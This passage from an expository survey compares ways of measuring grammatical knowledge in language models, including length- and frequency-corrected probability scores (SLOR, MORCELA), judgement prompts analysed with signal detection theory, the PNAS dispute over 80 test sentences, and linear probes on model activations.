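To find the best values for a model, Tjuatja and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts human ratings from L/N, U/N and 1/N. The 1,450 rated sentences were based on examples in *Linguistic Inquiry* and came from pairs in which both sentences were equally plausible. The researchers tested 16 base models from Pythia (14 million to 12 billion parameters) and OPT (125 million to 30 billion), and measured the correlations on sentences not used in the fitting.

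MORCELA matched people's ratings better than SLOR for every model. The gains were largest for the two biggest Pythia models, where the correlation rose by up to 0.17 over SLOR and 0.33 over raw log probability, to about 0.66. This was still well below the 0.86 correlation between two randomly chosen halves of the human raters.

The fitted values show that SLOR overcorrects for both word frequency and length. In the Pythia family, β fell from 0.89 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest, while γ rose from about 8 to almost 12. A γ of 11.6 adds 2.3 to the score of a five-token sentence and 0.6 to that of a twenty-token sentence. Most of the improvement came from adjusting γ. Adjusting β alone made little difference, though adjusting both worked best for all but the smallest model.

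This can change which sentence scores higher. In the example of the man and the surgeon, both sentences have five words, so γ does not affect the order, and B scores higher than A only if β is above 0.9. The fitted β was below 0.9 for all 16 models, so MORCELA would rank A first for any of them that assigned these invented probabilities.

Larger models need less correction for word frequency. Tjuatja and colleagues suspected that this is because larger models are better at predicting rare words from context. The name of a chemical compound is rare in general but may be fairly common in a scientific article, and a good model can predict it from the surrounding text. The word's rarity then hardly lowers the sentence's probability, so subtracting the word's full log frequency overcorrects.

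To test this, they ran the Pythia models on about 100 million tokens of text not used in training and measured how steeply a token's probability in context fell as the token became rarer. Models with a less steep fall generally had a lower β and agreed better with people's ratings. This supports the explanation, but the test compared only nine models from one family, and they differ in many ways besides how they handle rare words.

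The exact values may not carry over to other sentences or languages, as Tjuatja and colleagues acknowledge. γ may also correct for more than a fault in the models. *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?* (Lau, Armendariz and colleagues, 2020) lists sentence length among the influences on acceptability itself. If raters slightly prefer shorter sentences, a score fitted to their ratings will also reflect that preference, even though length doesn't affect grammaticality.

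### How well adjusted scores separate sentences

In the third test of their message-and-grammar framework, Hu and colleagues measured how well each score separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, which a correlation with ratings doesn't show. They used GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B and five English datasets: BLiMP, SCaMP, SyntaxGym, CoLA and the pairs from *Linguistic Inquiry*. They pooled all the sentences in a dataset and calculated the AUC for each score.

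Four of their five scores were log probability, mean log probability, frequency subtraction and SLOR. The fifth compares the model with a process that picks every token uniformly at random from the vocabulary. This amounts to adding a fixed bonus per token, about 10.8 for GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. SLOR needs word frequencies, which the researchers estimated from a million items of web text because the models' training data wasn't available.

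None of the ten combinations of model and score had an AUC above 0.75. Mean log probability and SLOR were consistently the best scores, so dividing by length helped somewhat. At an AUC of 0.75, an ungrammatical sentence scores higher than a grammatical one in a quarter of all pairings. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, the best cut-off would classify about 68 percent of a balanced set correctly, well below the models' 80 percent on minimal pairs.

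The explanation that Hu and colleagues give for both the improvement and its limits depends on how widely the scores vary. Subtracting U reduces the variation that comes from the messages if U rises and falls with L and doesn't vary too much itself. If σ_L and σ_U are the standard deviations of L and U and ρ is the correlation between them, then

$$\text{Var}(L - U) = \sigma_L^2 + \sigma_U^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_L\sigma_U$$

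This is smaller than the original variance, σ_L², whenever σ_U < 2ρσ_L. Suppose σ_L is 10, σ_U is 12 and ρ is 0.8. The variance falls from 100 to 52, and the standard deviation from 10 to about 7.2. If an error makes a sentence 1,000 times less probable without changing its word frequencies, it lowers both L and L − U by 6.9. If the scores again follow bell curves, the AUC for a pool of minimal pairs rises from 0.69 to 0.75. In this invented example, the correction removes almost half of the variance, but the scores of correct and incorrect sentences still overlap a great deal.

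The correction can even do harm when the sentences don't come from matched pairs. Hu and colleagues describe a test set in which all the grammatical sentences have common words and all the ungrammatical ones have rare words. Subtracting word frequencies there would favour the ungrammatical sentences.

They didn't test a fitted score like MORCELA, which might do better. But MORCELA uses the same three quantities (L, U and N), so anything that affects L without affecting word frequency or length would still affect its score.

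### Why plausibility remains

Plausibility is the most important of these influences. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" are both grammatical and have the same five words, so U and N are identical. The difference between their SLOR scores is therefore the difference between their log probabilities, divided by five. If a model gives the second sentence one-hundredth the probability of the first, its SLOR is lower by 0.92, and adjusting β or γ cannot change which sentence scores higher.

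An agreement error that makes a five-word sentence three times less probable lowers its SLOR by only 0.22, if the word frequencies stay about the same. An odd but correct sentence can therefore easily score below an ordinary sentence with a mistake.

Word frequencies are the same whatever order the words are in, so correcting for them doesn't remove the effect of plausibility, which depends on who does what to whom. *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (2025) accordingly treats SLOR as a measure of how well-formed a sentence is in both syntax and meaning. This is partly an advantage for predicting acceptability ratings, since people's ratings also reflect plausibility. It is a problem only if we want the score to measure grammaticality alone. Lau and colleagues accept that their models don't separate grammaticality from plausibility.

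Some recent studies use SLOR in comparisons or as a control rather than to judge a single sentence. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) studies sentences like "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sound fine at first but make no sense. It uses SLOR to control statistically for length, word frequency and contextual probability while testing another explanation of people's ratings. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) examines whether models trained on a human-scale amount of text have learned the grammar of "let alone". It compares how much the same grammatical change affects the SLOR of a sentence with "let alone" and one with "and".

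## Asking a model whether a sentence is acceptable

A string probability corrected for length and word frequency still depends on how plausible the sentence is, and a researcher cannot tell the model to ignore plausibility. With a judgement prompt, the researcher can ask about grammaticality alone. A model asked whether "The man bit the dog" is grammatical should answer yes, even though the event is unlikely.

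### What the question requires

In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) use verb agreement to show that answering a prompt takes more than grammar. A researcher can give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word, or put the same words in a prompt and ask which word is most likely to come next. The first method requires only a prediction, while the second also requires the model to treat the words as an example, connect the question to them and report the result as an answer. A model that did all this perfectly would give each verb the same probability with both methods, but its training doesn't guarantee that.

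The word "grammatical" is also ambiguous. People call a sentence ungrammatical when its syntax is broken, but also when they object to its spelling, its style or a preposition at the end. A model that answers "No" may be applying one of these other standards.

Developmental psychologists use the term *task demands* for challenges in a test that are unrelated to the ability it is supposed to measure. A young child may fail because the question is confusing, for example. Hu and Frank (2024) apply the term to language models in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, call it *auxiliary oversight* when researchers overlook such obstacles and conclude that a model lacks the ability. Correct answers can also mislead, for instance if the training text contained the test sentence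 along with its label.

### Question formats and ways to read the answer

With a yes/no question, the model judges one sentence at a time. In a *forced choice*, it gets two sentences and picks the better one. With a rating scale, it gives each sentence a number or a label such as "somewhat natural".

The simplest way to read the model's answer is to record the text it generates. But the program running the model usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can get different answers.

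Researchers can instead compare the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers before it writes anything. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the normalized score for "Yes" is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. This gives a graded score without randomness from sampling, but researchers can lose access to the probabilities. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI removed this access for one of its models two days before a conference accepted their paper.

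The answer format can make a large difference to how closely a model's judgments match people's. In *Evaluating Grammatical Well-Formedness in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024) asked two models about 2,469 English sentences from Lau and colleagues' back-translation experiment. They asked each model each question 50 times and averaged the answers. When the models chose between "natural" and "unnatural", the averages correlated with people's ratings at 0.83 for ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) and 0.66 for Vicuna, a smaller open model. On a four-point scale, ChatGPT's correlation was 0.84, but Vicuna's fell to 0.49. Vicuna rated nearly everything "somewhat natural", whether it was original English or a garbled translation.

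ChatGPT's figures are far above the 0.53 that SLOR reached with a small neural network on sentences from the same collection. But ChatGPT is a much larger model trained on much more text, so we can't credit the difference to the prompt. "Natural" is also ambiguous, because a common phrase seems more natural than a rare one even if both are correct. So a high correlation with naturalness ratings doesn't show that a model separates grammaticality from typicality.

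### Comparing answers with probabilities

Hu and Levy compared prompts with direct probability measurements on six models. Three were sizes of Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned family from Google with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The four experiments start with ordinary word prediction and move step by step away from it:

| Task | Direct measurement | What the prompt asks |
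|---|---|---|
| Predict a word | Probability of "wings" after "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large" | Which word comes next? |
| Compare two words | Probabilities of "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the" | Which of these two words is more likely to come next? |
| Judge one sentence | Probabilities of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" | Is this a good sentence of English? |
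| Compare two sentences | The same two probabilities | Which of these is the better English sentence? |

The word prediction task used 384 simple factual sentences and 222 items from March 2023 news articles, which were too recent to be in the models' training text. The word comparison task used 395 pairs, and the two grammar tasks used 735 minimal pairs.

Each task had three prompt wordings, which differed in how much text separated the test words from the model's answer. The simple question had the least, the instruction to "a helpful writing assistant" had more, and the complex question had the most.

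Direct measurement gave the best results, with a few exceptions in the two word tasks. Hu and Levy also compared, item by item, which answer each method preferred and how strongly. The correlation between the methods generally weakened as the task moved away from word prediction and as the wording moved away from a direct measurement. They conclude that a bad answer to a prompt doesn't prove that a model lacks a grammatical rule.

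The task with single sentences puts the prompts at a disadvantage, though. The direct method only had to give the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, whereas the prompts had to make "Yes" more probable than "No" for the grammatical sentence and less probable for the ungrammatical one. Suppose the normalized probability of "Yes" is 0.95 for "Every child has studied" and 0.80 for "Every child have studied". The model distinguishes the sentences, but it gets the second verdict wrong because "Yes" is still more probable than "No".

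Asking a model to compare two sentences in one prompt is a fairer test. Every model that performed above chance was more accurate this way than when judging single sentences, but direct measurement still did better.

The results also bear on a disagreement about how to interpret a model's mistakes. Linguists distinguish a speaker's *competence*, their knowledge of a language, from *performance*, which also depends on factors such as tiredness and distraction. Katzir argues that this distinction doesn't excuse a language model's errors, because extra time and resources won't help it recover from them as they help a person. Hu and Levy suggest treating the string probabilities as the model's competence and its answers to prompts as performance. They point out that a model can sometimes correct its errors if the prompt contains examples or if it writes out its reasoning first. A single wrong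 reply is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks competence, but this doesn't show that string probabilities are the right measure of competence.

### Separating yes-bias from sensitivity

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) reported the best-known negative result in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (*PNAS*). They tested two GPT-3 models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT. The test had 80 sentences, five grammatical and five ungrammatical for each of eight grammatical phenomena. They asked ten times whether each sentence was "grammatically correct in English" and recorded the generated answers.

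Overall accuracy was only 57 percent. None of the models did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences, and three quarters of all answers were "yes". The answers also changed when a question was repeated, with the less frequent answer coming up 1.84 times in ten on average. Dentella and colleagues consider this inconsistency unlike human judgement.

Some of this instability comes from sampling answers at default settings. If "yes" has a probability of 0.8 and "no" has 0.2, about two answers in ten will be "no". The answers vary because the model's preference is weak, even though its probabilities stay the same.

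The yes-bias is harder to interpret because a model might detect errors fairly well but need a lot of evidence before it answers "no", or it might hardly detect them at all. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases, but *signal detection theory* can. Psychologists also use it for people; for example, *Can adults learn L2 grammar after prolonged exposure under incidental conditions?* applies it to adults' judgements of sentences in an artificial language.

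The theory assumes that each sentence produces an internal score, and that the answer is "yes" if the score is above some cut-off. The scores of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences follow two bell curves of equal width. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. We can calculate it from the share of grammatical sentences that the model accepts, H, and the share of ungrammatical ones that it accepts, F:

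$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.95) is about 1.645. A separate number describes the bias:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(z(H) + z(F)\bigr)$$

A c of 0 is neutral, and a negative c is a bias toward "yes".

Suppose model A accepts 95 percent of good sentences and 60 percent of bad ones, while model B accepts 75 and 40 percent. Both are right 67.5 percent of the time on a balanced test. But A has a d′ of 1.645 − 0.253 = 1.39, and B has a d′ of 0.674 + 0.253 = 0.93. Model A is better at telling good sentences from bad ones, but its cut-off is too low. With a neutral cut-off, A's accuracy would rise to about 76 percent and B's to only about 68.

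The same calculation works for the three tested models. Half of the sentences they judged were grammatical, so the overall share of "yes" answers is the average of H and F, and the difference between H and F is twice the accuracy minus 1. For davinci3, 89.1 percent of answers were "yes" and accuracy was 55.6 percent. H is therefore 94.7 percent and F is 83.5 percent, a difference of 11.2 points.

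| | Good sentences accepted | Bad sentences accepted | Accuracy | d′ | Accuracy with a neutral cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (invented) | 95% | 60% | 67.5% | 1.39 | 76% |
| Model B (invented) | 75% | 40% | 67.5% | 0.93 | 68% |
| davinci2 | 69% | 51% | 59.0% | 0.47 | 59% |
| davinci3 | 95% | 84% | 55.6% | 0.64 | 63% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 68% | 57.0% | 0.45 | 59% |

The model with the strongest yes-bias and the lowest accuracy, davinci3, also has the highest sensitivity. That ranking is fragile, because z changes quickly when the acceptance rate is near 100 percent. If davinci3 had accepted 93 percent of the good sentences, its d′ would be 0.50. Removing the bias would barely raise the other two models' accuracy, and would raise even davinci3's to only about 63 percent. The models did have a yes-bias, but their accuracy was low mainly because their answers contained little information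 about grammaticality.

When the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are available, researchers can avoid the cut-off. They can calculate an AUC from the normalized probability of "Yes". The AUC doesn't change if every sentence gets the same boost toward "Yes". If the bell curves are right, it is about 0.84 for model A and 0.74 for model B. Or researchers can compare the "Yes" probabilities within each minimal pair, where a constant bias cancels out.

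Forced choice has its own bias, since a model may favor answer "1" whatever the sentences are. Researchers usually correct for this by asking twice, with the order reversed the second time. Suppose the log probability of picking the grammatical sentence is 3 higher than that of picking the other when the grammatical sentence comes first, but 1 lower when it comes second. The average of 3 and −1 is 1, which is the preference for the grammatical sentence. The remaining 2 is the preference for whichever sentence comes first.

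### The dispute over the 80 sentences

In a 2024 *PNAS* reply to Dentella and colleagues, *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues objected that the task also tests whether a model can interpret the phrase "grammatically correct". For each of the 80 sentences, they wrote a second one that differed only in the relevant grammatical feature, and compared the probabilities the models gave to the two. Davinci2 and davinci3 gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability always or nearly always, except when the sentences had several clauses nested inside one another. People also did badly on those, with an accuracy of 47.1 percent. The probability differences also predicted which sentences people accepted, with correlations of about 0.7 in size.

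They also questioned the answer key. Some of the sentences marked as ungrammatical use "themselves" for one person, and one group of participants accepted all of them. Sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work" were accepted by 43 percent of participants. Dentella and colleagues attribute deviations from the key to performance factors such as tiredness, but the reply argues that many speakers have a different grammar. A model that accepts such sentences may be following common usage, and whether that is an error depends on whose grammar counts as correct.

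The original experiment also let the models answer freely, while people had to press C for correct or N for not correct. When the models got the same instructions as the people, the yes-bias disappeared in all of them except davinci2. But davinci2 and davinci3 still performed near chance. This fits the calculation above, in which removing davinci3's bias would improve its accuracy only slightly. Two later models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, matched the original answer key better than the human participants did.

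In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) responded that the new test had replaced verdicts on single sentences with comparisons between two, and that less than half of its material came from the original study. With the best possible cut-off, the same string probabilities classified only 60 percent of sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58 percent for davinci3, nearly the same accuracy as the original answers. They also objected to Hu et al.'s scoring, which had counted the final C in one model's reply, "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", as a correct answer.

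The objection to the scoring seems fair, though one odd reply is weak evidence about the overall results. The poor result with a probability cut-off is expected, since a string's probability also depends on its message. That result doesn't undermine the comparison of minimal pairs.

Much of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Dentella and colleagues asked whether a model can give dependable verdicts on single sentences, as people can. Davinci2 and davinci3 could not, and the critics' own test with the C and N keys confirmed this. The critics asked whether the models are sensitive to grammatical errors at all, and the minimal pairs showed that they are. GPT-4's success shows that not all language models give poor verdicts, though the original sentences were available online and may have been in the training text of later models.

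### Two methods that beat raw probability

The prompts in these studies were fairly basic. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (Ide, Nishida and colleagues, 2024) compares nine methods on eight models, using BLiMP for English and CLiMP, a set of 16,000 minimal pairs, for Chinese. Three methods use the sentence's probability, either raw or corrected for length. Three more do the same after placing the sentence in a template, and a seventh places both sentences in one template. The last two prompt the model to choose the acceptable sentence from a pair (A or B) or to answer whether a single sentence is acceptable.

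The template is a statement such as "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable", followed by the sentence itself. The researchers compute the probability of the whole text. By the chain rule,

$$\log P(\text{template}, s) = \log P(\text{template}) + \log P(s \mid \text{template})$$

The first term is the same for both sentences of a pair, so only the second affects the comparison. The second term measures how probable the sentence is after an announcement that it will be acceptable. The announcement should make errors rarer, so an error should lower the faulty sentence's probability more than it does in ordinary text.

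When asking a separate yes/no question about each sentence, Ide and colleagues chose the sentence with the higher normalized probability of "Yes", which removes any constant bias toward "Yes". The table shows the percentage of correct choices on BLiMP for four of the nine methods. Results for methods that use a template or prompt are averaged over five wordings.

| Model | Raw probability | Probability in a template | A or B question | Yes/no probability |
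|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 79.6 | 84.4 | 77.4 | 73.6 |
| Llama-3, instruction-tuned | 77.1 | 83.5 | 81.9 | 88.9 |
| Mixtral | 82.5 | 84.0 | 76.5 | 84.1 |
| Mixtral, instruction-tuned | 82.3 | 83.5 | 80.5 | 84.0 |
| Qwen2 | 80.4 | 83.9 | 80.8 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2, instruction-tuned | 79.7 | 80.1 | 82.5 | 86.8 |

Yes/no probability was the best method for five of the six models. The scores of 88.9 and 89.0 percent are slightly above the 88.6 percent for a majority vote of people. In Chinese, however, the template gave the best results for every model, and yes/no probability did worse than raw probability for most of them.

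Instruction tuning raised Llama-3's yes/no accuracy by 15 points but lowered the accuracy of raw probability by 2.5. The tuning probably improved mainly the model's ability to answer the question, but a researcher could conclude that it had greatly improved the model's grammar or slightly damaged it, depending on which method they used.

Hu and Levy found that comparing two sentences in one prompt worked better than asking about them separately, but in Ide and colleagues' tests the A or B questions did worse than the yes/no ones. Scoring probably explains much of this difference, because Hu and Levy required a correct verdict on each sentence, while Ide and colleagues only compared the "Yes" probabilities within a pair. The models also favored one of the letters, which hurt their results on the A or B questions.

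With a template, accuracy fell as the acceptable sentence became longer than its partner, but it hardly fell with yes/no probability. Each method did better on different grammatical phenomena, so Ide and colleagues also combined the two by voting. With three votes from yes/no questions and two from templates, Qwen2 reached 90.2 percent accuracy, only slightly better than the 89.5 percent it reached with five votes from yes/no questions alone.

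All the models had trouble when both sentences in a pair contained the same words, as in "What reports did Rose hate and James find?" and "What did Rose hate reports and James find?". The two best methods averaged 71.6 percent accuracy on such pairs and 87.9 percent on the others. People's accuracy fell too, but only from 89.7 to 83.1 percent. Ide and colleagues suspect that the models aren't sensitive enough to word order. Vocabulary may also give clues in the other pairs, in which case those scores overstate how well the models judge sentence structure.

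Plausibility can also affect the verdicts. Some acceptable sentences in BLiMP make no sense, such as "All convertibles weren't there existing". Ide and colleagues acknowledge that asking about grammatical acceptability may not be enough to make a model judge only the form. They suggest telling it to ignore whether the sentence makes sense.

### Small models and task demands

If prompts fail because of task demands, the gap between the results of prompting and of comparing probabilities should shrink as models become more capable. Hu and Frank tested this on 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For grammar, they used 650 pairs from BLiMP and the minimal pairs from the *PNAS* reply. They compared the probabilities of the two sentences in each pair, and they also asked the model twice which sentence was more grammatical, reversing the order the second time.

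Direct measurement generally gave higher accuracy, and the gap was smaller in larger models. The statistical evidence for this is weak for grammar (p = 0.046, from a single prompt wording). Two model families, Pythia and OLMo, hardly changed with size and stayed close to chance when prompted. The pattern was much clearer for word prediction. It also appeared during the training of one OLMo model, whose direct predictions improved quickly and then levelled off while its prompted answers kept improving.

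This plausibly explains why Wang and colleagues got near-chance verdicts from Llama-3.2-1B, even though its string probabilities and activations both contained information about grammaticality. It also means that a graph of prompted accuracy against model size could make grammar seem to appear suddenly at a certain size, when smaller models had also learned it but couldn't answer the question.

The ranking of the two methods can reverse in larger models. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, using 1,048 minimal pairs and eight prompts. Comparing probabilities directly was more accurate for models below 70 billion parameters, but prompting was more accurate for models at or above that size. Hu and Levy's advice to prefer probabilities therefore doesn't apply to large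 models if the aim is to pick the grammatical sentence.

### Whether verdicts report the model's own probabilities

A model's judgments of acceptability could just be reports of the probabilities it assigns to strings. If so, typicality would influence the judgments in every way it influences the probabilities, and asking for them would add only the chance of a misreport.

Song and colleagues found surprisingly little agreement between the two methods, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25. Kappa is 0 if two sets of answers match only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they match perfectly. Suppose both methods pick the grammatical sentence in 85 percent of pairs. They would agree on about 75 percent of pairs if their errors were unrelated, and on only about 81 percent with a kappa of 0.25.

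Even if agreement is low, a model could still have some special access to its own probabilities, which Song and colleagues call introspection. To test for it, they compared each model's verdicts with its own string probabilities and with those of other models. A model's verdicts should match its own probabilities better than those of a very different model simply because similar models give similar answers. A comparison with a near twin, such as a copy trained in the same way from different random starting values, is therefore more informative. If model A's verdicts match A's probabilities better than they match its twin's, A may be using its own probabilities to reach them.

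The researchers used the 294 pairs on which the models and methods disagreed enough to be informative. The more similar two models were, the better one's verdicts matched the other's probabilities. But after accounting for similarity, the researchers found that a model's verdicts had no extra advantage in predicting its own probabilities. They conclude that the knowledge of grammar models can report is real but distinct from the knowledge they use to assign probabilities to strings.

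*Looking Inward* (2024) reached a more positive conclusion about introspection, using models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour, such as the second character of the answer they would give to a question. These models predicted themselves better than other models trained on the same facts did. However, they had no such advantage in predicting whether hints would sway their answers, and self-prediction often failed when the answers were long. Song and colleagues studied grammar and did not train models to predict themselves, so both results could be right.

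The verdicts don't just repeat the model's string probabilities, so they could be less affected by typicality. The low agreement doesn't show that they are, because misreading the question or relying on remembered advice about grammar would also lower it.

### Newer models and human disagreement

Most of these tests assign each pair one right answer. In *Linguistically-Informed Evaluation of LLMs on Acceptability Judgments in a Forced-Choice Paradigm*, Liu and Reiter (2026) asked whether models also match how people's judgements vary. They used 1,184 sentence pairs based on examples from *Linguistic Inquiry*, for which Sprouse and colleagues had collected choices from 307 native speakers. Five models judged each pair 50 times: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

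People agreed with the linguists' published judgements about 93 percent of the time, and most of the models agreed more often. To compare the spread of the results, Liu and Reiter grouped the pairs by grammatical phenomenon and calculated the *Wasserstein distance* between the models' and people's accuracy rates, which is how far one set of values has to move to match the distribution of the other. It was smallest for Llama, at 0.019, and largest for Claude, at 0.042. GPT-3.5 had a distance of 0.023 even though it was the least accurate and least consistent model, so a small distance doesn't mean that a model judges grammar well.

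The distance can be small even when a model and people find different things difficult. If people score 80 percent on one phenomenon and 95 percent on another, and a model's scores are the reverse, the distance is zero. Something similar happened here. People did worst on ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the listener can supply, scoring about 80 percent, while the models did worst on binding, the rules for words such as "herself". When Liu and Reiter compared the individual items within each phenomenon, the models differed most from people on binding and quantifiers ("all", "some").

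GPT-4o, GPT-OSS and Claude chose the same sentence nearly every time on many items where people were divided. This may be partly due to Liu and Reiter's use of a *temperature* of 0.5, which squares the probabilities of the possible next tokens and rescales them to sum to 1. A preference of 80 to 20 becomes one of about 94 to 6, so the answers agree more often than they would if sampled from the model's original probabilities. Fifty answers from one model are also not equivalent to the judgements of 50 people, who may have slightly different grammars.

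GPT-OSS-120B is a reasoning model, so it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Its distance from the human results was 0.021, close to GPT-3.5's. Liu and Reiter didn't compare it with a version that answers immediately, so we can't tell from this result whether reasoning improves acceptability judgments.

They also varied the prompt, asking the models to respond as a linguist with long instructions or as an ordinary participant with short ones. This made little difference overall, and neither role was consistently better. Goldberg, Rakshit and Hu report a stronger effect for GPT-4o, which could match either untrained speakers' or experts' grammaticality judgements depending on how they framed the question. When experts and untrained speakers disagree, researchers can't score a verdict that changes with the framing until they decide whose standard counts as correct.

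## Reading grammaticality from a model's internal activations

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. It needs no judgement prompt or string probability, but it will use any difference between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in its training data. Its accuracy is therefore evidence about grammaticality only if the two groups don't also differ in something simpler, such as how probable the sentences are.

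### Building a probe

A language model processes text from left to right, so only the activations at the last token, usually a full stop or question mark, can reflect the whole sentence. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) gives another reason to read activations at the end of a sentence. When Marks and Tegmark moved activations from one run of a model into another, those at a statement's last word and closing punctuation affected whether the model called the statement true.

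In Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, each layer produces 4,096 numbers for this token. Call this list h. A *logistic* probe turns it into a probability:

$$P(\text{grammatical} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight from the list w, adds up the results and a constant b, and uses the function σ to convert the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until the probe gives the correct labels high probabilities. A penalty on large weights makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training sentences.

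A *mass-mean* probe is simpler. Average the activations of all the grammatical sentences to get μ₁, and those of the ungrammatical ones to get μ₀. The probe is the difference between them:

$$\theta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

If the activations are centred so that their overall average is zero, a sentence counts as grammatical when θ · h is positive.

Suppose a model had only two activations per sentence, where a grammatical error lowered the first by 2 and each step up in plausibility raised both by 2.

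| Sentence | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Implausible | (−1, −2) | (−3, −2) |
| Neutral | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Plausible | (3, 2) | (1, 2) |

The averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so θ is (2, 0) and the mass-mean score is twice the first number. The probe rejects the implausible grammatical sentence, which scores −2, and accepts the plausible ungrammatical one, which scores 2. It classifies four of the six sentences correctly.

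A logistic probe trained with only a small penalty on its weights would roughly compute the first number minus the second. That difference is 1 for every grammatical sentence and −1 for every ungrammatical one, so the probe would classify all six correctly. But its direction would differ from the one in which an error moves the activations, because training would tilt it to cancel out plausibility. Marks and Tegmark consider this a weakness of logistic probes when the aim is to find how a model represents a property, not just to classify sentences.

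In each row, the grammatical sentence's mass-mean score is 4 higher than the ungrammatical sentence's. The probe therefore makes no mistakes on minimal pairs but fails with a fixed cut-off, just as string probability does.

### Training on damaged sentences

Wang and colleagues trained logistic probes without linguists' examples so that they could keep the grammar benchmarks for testing. They used 50,000 sentences from newspaper articles and old books as the grammatical group. For the ungrammatical group, they damaged a copy of each sentence by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring tokens. Inserting a word produced, for example, "She bursts into tears fringe and walks away."

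Some originals contain mistakes, and some damaged copies are still good English. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 judge 5,000 sentences of each kind, and it accepted about 94 percent of the originals and 6 percent of the copies. They used a fifth of the data to choose the best layer, which was usually near the middle of the model.

People rarely make errors like "tears fringe", so this training set is a crude approximation of real ungrammatical sentences. The probe could have learned just to detect garbled text. The benchmarks are a much harder test because their typical error is one wrong verb form or pronoun in an otherwise correct sentence.

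The probes still did better than mean log probability on all three English benchmarks. The table shows the models with the smallest and largest gains on BLiMP, using the midpoints of the confidence intervals.

| Test | OLMo-3-7B, probability | OLMo-3-7B, probe | Gemma-2-9B, probability | Gemma-2-9B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, pooled (AUC) | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| BLiMP, within pairs (accuracy) | 80% | 81% | 75% | 88% |
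| CoLA (AUC) | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| SyntaxGym (AUC) | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.69 |

The improvement is clear, but even the best of these AUCs is far from perfect.

The probe's advantage over probability is most consistent when the sentences are pooled, where Hu and colleagues predicted that probability would do poorly. For all six models, the probe's AUC was at least as high as probability's in each of BLiMP's 12 categories of error.

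Within pairs, which method is more accurate depends on the kind of error. The probes did much better on words like "ever", which normally need a negative context, with 80 to 91 percent of pairs correct compared with 67 to 72 percent for probability. But probability was more accurate for all six models in two categories. On agreement between a pronoun and its antecedent, as in "The cats licked themselves", probability got 98 or 99 percent of pairs correct and the probes got 90 to 98 percent. On ellipsis, probability got 82 to 89 percent correct and the probes got 71 to 78 percent.

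Wang and colleagues also tested the probes on pairs of sentences that differ only in plausibility, such as one where an actor wins an award and one where he wins a battle. This time, string probability did better than the probes. A randomly inserted word usually makes a sentence senseless as well as ungrammatical, so the probes could have learned to detect nonsense. The result suggests that they mostly learned something else, though they may still be somewhat sensitive to plausibility.

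### From one kind of error to another

Li and Kim tested how much a very simple probe could find. They used mass-mean probes on the last layer of 25 base models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, without searching for the best layer. To keep the identity of the last token from affecting the result, they subtracted the average activations for that token.

They fitted each probe to 1,600 sentences and repeated this 100 times with different random samples. For comparison, they fitted other probes to the same kind of data with shuffled labels. A probe counted as a *success* if its accuracy was significantly higher than the shuffled version's and at least 5 percentage points higher on average. This is a low bar, since a probe with 56 percent accuracy can pass it.

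In the first experiment, the researchers fitted the probes to examples from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested them on BLiMP's 67 datasets, each covering one narrow type of error. The probes succeeded on 9 datasets (13.4 percent) for the smallest model, Pythia-14M, and on 63 (94.0 percent) for the largest, Qwen3-14B. For every other model, they succeeded on at least 27.

Li and Kim then compared the probe's scores for the two sentences in each minimal pair, as the usual test does with string probabilities. The probe was up to 13.4 points less accurate than probability in small models, but up to 6.9 points more accurate in larger ones. It was more accurate in nearly every model on some datasets, but less accurate than probability on others.

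Wang and colleagues' probes beat probability on BLiMP pairs even in a model with one billion parameters. These probes were more flexible than Li and Kim's and used the best layer, so some of the weakness that Li and Kim found in small models may come from their simpler method.

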